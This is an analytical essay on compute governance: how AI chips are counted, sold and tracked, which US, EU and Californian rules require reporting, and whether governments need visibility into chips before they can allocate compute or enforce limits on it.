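# Visibility as a Prerequisite for Allocating AI Compute and Enforcing Limits on It

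## AI chips, their route to the user, and what governments try to do with them

Compute governance is the attempt to influence artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", it runs on. Compute comes from a fairly small class of expensive processors, and a government can subsidise them, ration them or forbid their sale. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China since October 2022, and several governments buy them for their own researchers. A recurring question is how much a government needs to know about the processors and their users before any of these measures can work.

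### What an AI chip is and how to count compute

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for training or running AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Running the finished model, called inference, happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Both require a vast number of multiplications and additions. Many of these can be done independently, so a chip that does thousands at once is far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, calls its AI chips GPUs, after the graphics cards they descend from. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium series. Phones and games consoles also contain chips that can run small models, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, exclude these from their definition and advise governments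 to leave them alone.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000 at launch, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. A chip of this kind draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously. A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable models of its day, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips.

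The reason for such numbers is arithmetic. Engineers count compute in operations, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. A chip has a speed, in operations per second, and a training run has a size, in total operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short and imprecise format that suits AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, which President Trump later revoked, obliging American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. On a single H100 such a run would take

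10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years.

Fifty thousand H100s would need 10⁶ seconds, a little under twelve days, if every chip ran at its rated peak the whole time. None does, so a month is more likely. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers connect them with very fast links and usually keep them in one data centre.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes the speedup from skipping zeros in the data.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is known to be flawed because it takes speed from the specification sheet and ignores memory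 and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The totals are also estimates, because chip companies mostly do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI works from revenue, prices and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. It also uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

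### From the designer to the renting customer

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the design process ends in files that describe the chip's physical layout. The designer sends these files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC buys its most advanced machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them, and combines the processor with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

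Information about a chip is probably best at the foundry, which knows what it is making, how many, and who placed the order. But the foundry may not know who the order is ultimately for. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* discusses a case in which chips made by TSMC ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions, and the US government responded with a rule requiring more checks in the making of advanced chips.

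Other companies then turn the chips into working machines. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build servers around the chips, often eight to a server, and sell them under their own names. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue. For much of the rest, Nvidia's invoice names a server maker or distributor rather than the organisation that will use the chip.

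Nvidia's *Segment Information* separates direct customers, who buy from the company, from indirect customers further down the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Taiwan buy much of its data-centre hardware, but Nvidia estimates that about 76% of the revenue from those sales in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia has to estimate even this broad regional share.

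A distributor buys in bulk and supplies resellers, who supply smaller buyers. Each seller knows its customer's order, address and whatever else the customer chooses to declare. A reseller who sells two hundred servers to a new company in a third country knows the company's name and delivery address, but not whether it will keep the servers, and has little commercial reason to ask. The chip designer, two or three sales removed from the buyer, may learn of the company through a partner's report or a request for technical support, or may never learn of it.

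Many chips skip these steps because the big cloud companies buy directly. Google's TPUs take an even shorter route. Google orders them through Broadcom, another chip designer, which places the manufacturing order with TSMC, and most of them go into Google's own data centres. Google can therefore account for most of its TPUs from design to installation, which nobody can do for a server that has passed through three resellers.

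The end user is the organisation that finally holds or operates the chips. Often this is a data-centre company that rents them out, which knows exactly where they are and something about its customers. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, this includes the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. The operator can make a fair guess at the kind of work from the traffic, because a model that serves the public needs a constant connection, whereas a training run mostly reads data stored on site. The operator does not normally see what the customer is computing, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep that private.

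Only the customer renting the chips knows which model it is training and why, and that customer may be in another country and never touch a chip. This arrangement is ordinary. Nvidia's *Business*, the part of its annual filing that describes its operations, mentions AI developers who build and run their models on Nvidia hardware at cloud providers. A list of chip owners therefore does not show who uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the compute that developers use separately from the compute they own. No single company on the route has all the information, and a government has only what these companies file with it or what its own investigators find.

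### Three capacities and four properties

In a February 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues argued that compute can strengthen three capacities of government, which they called visibility, allocation and enforcement. The paper's nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, and they did not all endorse every idea in it.

They define visibility as the ability to understand how actors use, develop and deploy AI, and which actors matter most at the frontier. A law requiring cloud companies to report any customer who rents a very large amount of compute would increase visibility. For AI chips, visibility means a government's ability to know who holds them, where they are, who uses them and for what.

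Allocation is the ability to direct AI development by changing which actors and projects get capabilities, and compute is the most practical thing to redistribute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) cite the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that provides public compute for research. Allocation also includes taking compute away, and Sastry and colleagues describe export controls on a rival country as "negative redistribution".

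Enforcement is the ability to prevent somebody from breaking a rule or to respond when they do. A regulator that discovers a developer running a dangerous system might have the data centre shut it down. Several of the paper's examples instead make the breach impossible. One is a chip that can form fast links with only a few others, so that no buyer could assemble a cluster large enough for a forbidden training run. Such chips did not exist when the paper was written.

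The authors concede that visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap. Refusing chips to a company that has broken a safety rule is a way of using allocation for enforcement, and a regulator needs some visibility to find out whether a subsidy reached the right laboratories.

AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. The paper explains the focus on compute by four properties that the other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree.

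Compute is *detectable* because a large cluster needs a large building and a power contract. Heim and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip system, it would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They acknowledge that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite picture of the roof does not reveal whether the machines inside are training a model. In their shorter summary, they went further and wrote that the chips for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The claim about acquisition now looks too strong, because Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025.

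Compute is also *excludable*. Using a chip requires possessing it or renting time on it, and whoever possesses it can cut a user off. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Compute is *quantifiable* too, because officials can count chips and read their speeds from a data sheet, whereas there is no good unit for measuring talent.

The last property is *concentrated supply*. Because TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers have so few competitors, a government with influence over them can affect most of the world's AI chip production at its source. This concentration could erode, since Huawei's chips, which are made through a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other three properties belong to the hardware and should last longer, although a regulator learns less from them as better algorithms make it possible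 to get the same results with fewer chips.

### Licences, end-use checks and BIS

The American government has restricted compute mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on which commercial goods, including chips, legally need an export licence to leave the country. It also decides on licence applications together with other departments and investigates breaches. A licence allows a named seller to send a stated quantity of a stated item to a named buyer for a stated use, often with conditions attached.

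According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, whether a chip needs a licence depends on its destination and on technical characteristics such as its processing performance and the speed of its memory and connections. Since October 2023 it has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered, so Nvidia needs a licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, just as it would to ship to China.

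An application's chances depend on how officials review it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant shows why the particular sale deserves an exception, which for most purposes amounts to a ban. Under case-by-case review, they judge each sale on its merits. In February 2026 the government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200, an improved H100, to specific customers in China, provided the chips are first inspected in the United States. When Nvidia filed its report, it had earned nothing under that licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

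A licence rests largely on what the applicant tells BIS. BIS can test those statements with an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer before the decision or after delivery. The official checks whether the buyer is the business it claimed to be and, after delivery, whether the goods are there and used as the application described. Sastry and colleagues describe such checks as a comparatively cheap way to find out whether chips have left their last reported user. However, the official needs an address to visit and learns only where the chips were on that day. BIS also relies on companies to look for signs of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide, describes BIS guidance on common diversion tactics and on warning signs, some of them specific to data centres and cloud providers.

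The amount of knowledge needed to apply these rules varies widely. An exporter can tell that a shipment to Shanghai needs a licence from just the chip model and the delivery address. To approve a sale to a particular customer, BIS has to judge who will use the chips and for what, and the people who could confirm this may be a reseller in one country and a data-centre operator in another. Many advocates of compute governance treat visibility as a prerequisite for allocating compute and enforcing limits on it, but the shipment to Shanghai can be stopped with very little visibility.

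## Five things a government might know about compute

A delivery address is enough to stop the shipment to Shanghai. If the same chips go to a data centre in Malaysia and a company in Beijing rents them there, the address is no help, and BIS needs the name of the tenant. People use "visibility" for both kinds of knowledge and for several others, which makes it hard to say whether a given policy needs it. The word covers at least five kinds of information:

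1. *Supply*: how many AI chips of each model companies have made and sold.
2. *Buyers*: who paid for the chips at each sale along the way.
3. *Location*: which building each chip is in today.
4. *Owners and users*: who possesses the chips now, and who decides what runs on them.
5. *Workload*: what the chips are computing, including which model they are training and for whom.

Suppose a distributor in Singapore buys a thousand chips and sells them to a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, which rents them to a start-up training an image generator. Supply has risen by a thousand chips. The buyers are the distributor and then the data-centre company, which is now the owner. The location is Johor, the user is the start-up, and the workload is training the image generator. If a weapons laboratory takes over the start-up's lease, the user and workload change, but the sales records and satellite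 pictures stay the same.

### How many chips exist

Supply is the best known of the five, because a handful of designers account for most of it. A government with authority over Nvidia and TSMC could ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold and TSMC how many it has made, but everyone else has to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes its dataset as the most complete public picture of the world's stock. The dataset covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI says make up "the large majority" of AI compute. The group is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI hardware and has disclosed shipments of its two main chip generations. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium, for which known data centres provide a minimum and the other evidence is mostly indirect.

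Epoch AI's count of the world's AI compute leaves out some smaller manufacturers, but they would add little to the total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts the output of nine Chinese designers besides Huawei, including Alibaba and Baidu. Their chips add up to about 204,000 H100e, or 1% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. But they make up about 7% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, so the omission matters more for anyone studying China.

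### Who bought them

A buyer is whoever pays the invoice, and one chip can have several buyers before it reaches a data centre. Records such as invoices, customs declarations and licence applications each cover one step, and different companies and agencies hold them. Public data mostly stops at the first buyer, which may be a server maker, so Epoch AI has to infer where the chips went next from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

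A chip registry would track each chip through all of these steps. In the version that Sastry and colleagues discuss, every producer, seller and reseller reports each transfer of an AI chip to a shared ledger. Each chip carries an identifier, possibly one based on tiny physical irregularities that are hard to copy. An auditor can then pick a chip, look up its last reported holder and ask to see it. A smuggler could still file false reports, but a named company would then be responsible for a chip it could not show the auditor.

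A factory might also make "ghost chips" and never register them. The paper describes this as unlikely because advanced chips are difficult to manufacture, and suggests that inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with the materials it buys. Its precedent for reporting is the American rule that businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. Nobody has built an international registry of this kind. Such a registry would give whoever ran it a detailed view of the industry, and the paper calls for resolving questions about privacy and misuse first.

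### Where they are

Sales records go out of date when someone moves a server. An inspector can read serial numbers on site, and location verification could in principle check a chip's location remotely. Outside researchers can do neither, so they look for data centers instead.

A large AI data centre is easy to tell apart from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. To estimate the chips inside from the power, they usually assume that the building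 contains whatever chips its owner was buying at the time.

Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can go badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate of a site's computing power in megawatts is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Permits and company statements help, but they record plans that may change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using images as an independent check on them.

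Coverage has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the 13 American sites in the first version, in November 2025, had about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the figure was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026 it was 46%, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 30% to 79%, so the share of AI compute that the public can locate is very uncertain.

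What is missing is probably not spread evenly. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and they are not small in any sense that matters to a regulator. At 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 system, plus the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment, a 100-megawatt site could hold

100,000 kW ÷ (10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 H100s.

At their rated peak, these would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over eight days, so a site that researchers might well miss could complete a run large enough to be reportable under the 2023 executive order. A government can find such sites more reliably than researchers can, using electricity records and its own satellites. Even so, officials can identify a data center from a satellite image but can't determine whether a particular diverted server is inside.

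### Who owns them and who uses them

When a company builds a data centre for its own models, it both owns and uses the data centre. Much of the confusion about visibility comes from assuming this is the normal case.

The largest owners of AI compute are fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An American regulator could easily contact all five. Ownership of the rest is less clear. Epoch AI assigns "a significant minority" of compute to a category called Other, which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, as well as research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. The category also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, which made up around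 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and seem to belong mostly to companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind these figures, counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. For users there is a newer and much smaller dataset. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers as of December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, central estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
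|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval and is the only one of the five that was mainly an AI developer and owned most of the compute it used. Google's total holdings are comparatively well known, but the top of Google DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its own products. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the world total. This fits with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which concludes that the five largest developers probably use less than half. The dataset has no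 figures for who uses the rest.

Cloud companies could fill much of this gap, since they know whom they bill. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require them to verify who each customer is and who controls it, and perhaps to report the largest customers to a regulator. The Biden administration proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American clouds in January 2024 but never finalized it. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China.

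ChinaTalk's estimates suggest roughly how much uncertainty grows once chips leave the company accounts. For foreign chips that China bought legally, the top of the 90% range is 1.4 times the bottom. The ratio is two for Chinese-made chips, three for compute rented abroad and seven for smuggled chips. The largest unknown among the rented clusters is one in Johor that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok. An inspector could find every chip in that cluster in its documented location and still learn nothing about a customer in Beijing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise says of its own data that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it.

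### What they are running

A government might know who uses a set of chips without knowing what they use them for. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its compute, so estimates of its total are among the better ones. Epoch AI thinks the company split that compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and R&D. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a government that knew the exact total would therefore not know the size of OpenAI's next model. Workloads are harder to infer at Google and Meta, which also use AI chips to choose advertisements and rank posts.

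The public learns about workloads mostly from developers, whose disclosures are often incomplete. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's downloadable models, found no information on the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. It notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models (those whose developers do not release the model files).

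A data-centre operator bills by the chip-hour, and the bill sets a ceiling on what the customer can have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for thirty days can perform at most

1,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ per second) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about a twentieth of a 10²⁶ run. The operator can rule out a very large training run from this alone. Ruling one in is harder, because a customer with enough chip-hours may be running a popular chatbot. A customer could also divide its work among several clouds, and then nobody would see the total unless a regulator added up the bills.

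Workload monitoring in the stricter sense would try to establish what the calculation was. Reading this off the chip is impractical because a chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions. Sastry and colleagues describe methods in which the developer supplies the evidence and a regulator checks it. In one, the chips keep a log that is cryptographically protected against forgery, and the developer later shows it to an inspector. Another, proof-of-learning, uses the fact that training proceeds in small steps. The developer saves copies of the partly trained model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector reruns the training for a few of the intervals and checks whether it leads from one copy to the next.

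Proof-of-learning can confirm that a declared run took place and how much compute it used, but it cannot by itself rule out an undeclared run in the same data centre. To do that, the regulator has to compare the operations the developer has accounted for with the most the data centre could have performed in the same period, which requires knowing how many chips are on site. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both workload classification and workload verification as unsolved. As of the end of 2026, no government relies on either.

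### What companies have to report

The United States briefly required companies to report several of these kinds of information. The executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The initial threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal links, or about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit rate. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. Congress has not replaced the order with a general duty to report clusters or training runs.

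The remaining federal duties come from export control, so they cover chips on their way to a recipient. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule for foundries and chip-packaging firms. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is subject to control unless it has good grounds to think otherwise. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that foundries must also check and report on some of the chip designers they supply. These requirements improve the government's knowledge of supply and first buyers, where its information was already best.

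The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them, so BIS receives information even about sales it does not review. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Sellers and operators therefore have a reason to ask who the tenants are, but this does not amount to a general duty to tell the government.

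California and the European Union base their disclosure rules on models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. The law doesn't require developers to disclose how many chips they have or where those chips are. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

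The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. It must also keep records of the compute and time the training took, and the Commission's AI Office can demand them. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Separate energy rules require most European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their location, size and electricity use every year. Epoch AI's researchers start to miss sites at 200 times that size, but the reports do not count AI chips.

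The European and Californian thresholds both depend on developers counting their own operations honestly. Neither regulator can measure those operations independently, and a developer that stays out of the European market doesn't have to notify the European regulator. Sastry and colleagues, who advocate more reporting, acknowledge that a regulator holding every company's cluster sizes and training plans would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

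### Which rules need which information

A ban on sales to one country requires little of this information, at least until buyers start to evade it. A cap on sales requires a running total of sales to each buyer or country. A licence for a named user depends on the chips staying with that user, and a limit on the size of training runs requires somebody to add up the operations used to train a single model, wherever they took place. The table separates what an official needs to apply each rule from what they need to catch evasion. A dash means that the rule largely doesn't require the information.

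| Rule | Supply | Buyers | Location | Owners and users | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to one country | – | To apply it: the buyer's country and headquarters | To catch evasion: chips that moved on after delivery | To catch evasion: front companies and foreign tenants | – |
| Cap on sales to a country or company | To catch evasion: sales missing from the count | To apply it: a running total for each buyer or country | To catch evasion: chips that crossed a border later | To catch evasion: one company buying under several names | – |
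| Licence for a named user | – | To apply it: the declared buyer and any resellers | To catch evasion: whether the chips arrived and stayed | To apply it: who will hold the chips and who will rent them | Only if the licence restricts the use |
| Limit on the size of training runs | – | – | To catch evasion: large clusters that nobody declared | To apply it: the developer behind each run | To apply it: total operations for each model |

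## The argument that visibility comes first, premise by premise

The claim that a government must see compute before it can steer or limit it rests on a short argument:

1. Officials can punish a breach only if they know that it happened.
2. Officials can steer compute towards some recipients and away from others only if they can tell the recipients apart.
3. Both kinds of knowledge consist of information about AI chips and the people who use them.
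4. Therefore visibility has to come before allocation and enforcement.

Sastry and colleagues do not present the argument in this form, but their paper contains all its parts. Later writers state the conclusion more strongly. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that enforcing export controls "requires the ability to verify compliance." Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that limits on training compute and requirements to report it "cannot be verified or enforced" unless somebody monitors how the chips are used.

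### The case for each premise

The premise about penalties is close to a truism. Sastry and colleagues imagine a law that requires safety measures during the training of frontier models. A court can fine a firm for ignoring this law only if someone discovers the violation. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2007) also defines public enforcement as the use of officials "to detect and to sanction violators".

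How much officials have to find out depends on what the rule forbids. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, the offender expects to lose a tenth of whatever the state can collect, so the threat deters only people with at least 500 to lose. If the state reliably punishes the act itself, the threat deters anyone with at least 50 to lose. Export controls punish the act, so BIS has to show that a company shipped controlled chips without a licence, but not that anyone used them to design a weapon.

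BIS still has to find the shipment, and harsher penalties are a poor substitute for detection because a front company that exists to make one delivery may have almost nothing to lose. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) also cites research in which the certainty of detection mattered far more than the severity of punishment.

The premise about telling recipients apart comes from the paper's discussion of allocation. Sastry and colleagues say that policymakers can promote the uses of AI they prefer, provided they can identify the actors likely to pursue them. Later they call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing reliably in advance which actors or projects will be beneficial or harmful. This is hard to know even when applicants are honest, since most users of compute do a mixture of useful, harmless and possibly harmful things.

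The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, although it looks like a formality. A public programme that gives computer time to researchers can choose between two proposals by reading them, without knowing how many chips there are in Malaysia. If "visibility" includes everything an official reads on an application form, the conclusion is true but trivial, because nobody can apply a rule while knowing nothing. The argument is useful to a government only if visibility goes beyond the seller's records and the applicant's own statements, and means knowing where chips are after delivery, who uses them and what they compute.

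### What the same authors concede

Some passages in the paper by Sastry and colleagues fit badly with the idea that visibility must come first. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the three capacities overlap, which makes it hard to put them in a fixed order. When BIS issues a licence, for example, it decides who gets chips and also obtains a record of the buyer and the declared use, so allocation produces some of the visibility.

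A restriction can even come first and make it easier to see the chips later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that would have to cooperate to monitor them.

Sastry and colleagues also write that enforcement "naturally complements" the other two capacities, and that greater visibility helps regulators target their investigations. This is a weaker claim than calling visibility a prerequisite, because a complement improves something that could exist without it.

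Sastry and colleagues make their most damaging concession in a footnote about export controls. The controls target whole countries and organisations "by necessity", because governments cannot reliably monitor or control how the chips are exported. This counts against the premise that a government needs visibility before it can restrict compute, since the United States lacked that visibility and imposed a broader restriction than it would otherwise have needed. Sastry and colleagues list the harms of this breadth, which include depriving harmless research of chips, giving the target country a stronger incentive to make its own, and creating the impression that researchers are under suspicion because of where they come from.

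### Three things "prerequisite" could mean

Writers who call visibility a prerequisite could mean any of these:

- *Any restriction.* No limit on compute works without visibility.
- *Selective restrictions.* A limit that treats some users differently from others does not work without visibility.
- *Effectiveness.* Some limits work without visibility, but they work better with it.

A limit "works" here if it substantially reduces the compute available to the people it targets, even if they still get some chips.

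The choice between these readings affects how a government should spend its budget. If no restriction works without visibility, the government should build its chip registry or inspection service before it bans anything. If visibility merely improves restrictions, the government can impose a ban right away and weigh spending on the registry against spending on customs officers and prosecutors. BIS can't easily pay for all of them. Avellar describes its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and thinks the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would still leave it short of resources.

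### Testing the readings on four restrictions

If one company made all the world's AI chips and its government ordered it to stop selling them, the government would only have to watch that company's factories. It wouldn't need to know who would have bought the chips or how they would have used them, because anyone without chips would stay without them. This refutes the claim that *no* restriction works without visibility.

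The order does nothing about chips already sold, and it fails once a second producer appears, as Huawei has in the real market. It also stays this simple only while it applies to every buyer. If the government lets the company sell to hospitals again, somebody has to check that each buyer is a hospital and that it keeps the chips.

Now suppose that the company may sell to anyone, but the government collects a 25% tax on each chip as it leaves the factory. On an H100 at its launch price of about $34,000, the tax is $8,500. If the company passes on the whole tax, a developer that wants 50,000 of them pays an extra $425 million. Some buyers will order fewer chips or none, so the tax changes who gets compute without officials needing to identify any buyer.

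But the government can't choose which buyers a tax drives out. A university with a fixed grant will probably stop buying long before an advertising company or a foreign army does. Sastry and colleagues see the same problem with an annual cap on chip production, which would raise prices for people who already struggle to afford compute and give the government little help in choosing who gets it. A tax rebate for universities would solve part of the problem, but officials would then have to find out which buyers are universities and whether they resell what they buy. The tax therefore counts against the claim that any restriction requires visibility, but not against the narrower claim that selective restrictions do.

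Income tax is some evidence that collecting at a convenient point works. Cheng reports that American taxpayers comply far more with the tax on wages, interest and dividends than with the tax on other income. Employers withhold tax before paying workers, and banks report the interest they pay. Cheng presents this as a success for "structure", meaning rules that make a breach unprofitable or troublesome, over "fiat", meaning a bare prohibition with a penalty. But it also depends on visibility, because the tax office gets its information from employers and banks instead of relying on each taxpayer's honesty. A chip tax at the factory gate likewise depends on an accurate count of chips, but officials can make that count in a few factories instead of thousands of data centres.

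A restriction on chips already delivered is harder to enforce. Suppose a government decides that nobody in a certain country may keep the AI chips they lawfully bought last year. The rule is completely blunt, since it applies to every owner, but the chips are now in buildings the government may not know about, and the owners want to keep them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would first have to locate the chips, either through owners' declarations and physical visits or by monitoring the factories where new chips are made. They would then have to keep the chips under observation with security cameras or secure mechanisms on the chips themselves.

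*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, discusses an extreme version of this. Rival states that don't trust each other's monitoring could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors would need to know where each chip was, but not what it had been computing. One undeclared building full of running chips could defeat the arrangement.

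This case shows that the distinction between blunt and selective rules is not quite enough. A seller who refuses to deliver chips still has them, so the refusal is all the enforcement needed. After delivery, someone else has the chips, and enforcing even a rule that treats all owners alike requires finding them first. A chip with a remote off-switch would be an exception, because the seller or regulator would have some control after the sale.

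A limit on one kind of training run requires the most knowledge. Suppose that developers may do anything they like with their chips except train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), enforcing such a threshold means specifying which types of chip to track and then verifying all compute above the threshold. It is not enough to inspect the largest data centres, because developers may be able to divide a run between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a larger run. If they were H100s working at their rated peak, one such group would need

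10²⁶ ÷ (5,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Ten groups would need a little under twelve days if exchanging data took no time. In practice it would take some, but a regulator who visited only sites with 50,000 chips would still miss all ten.

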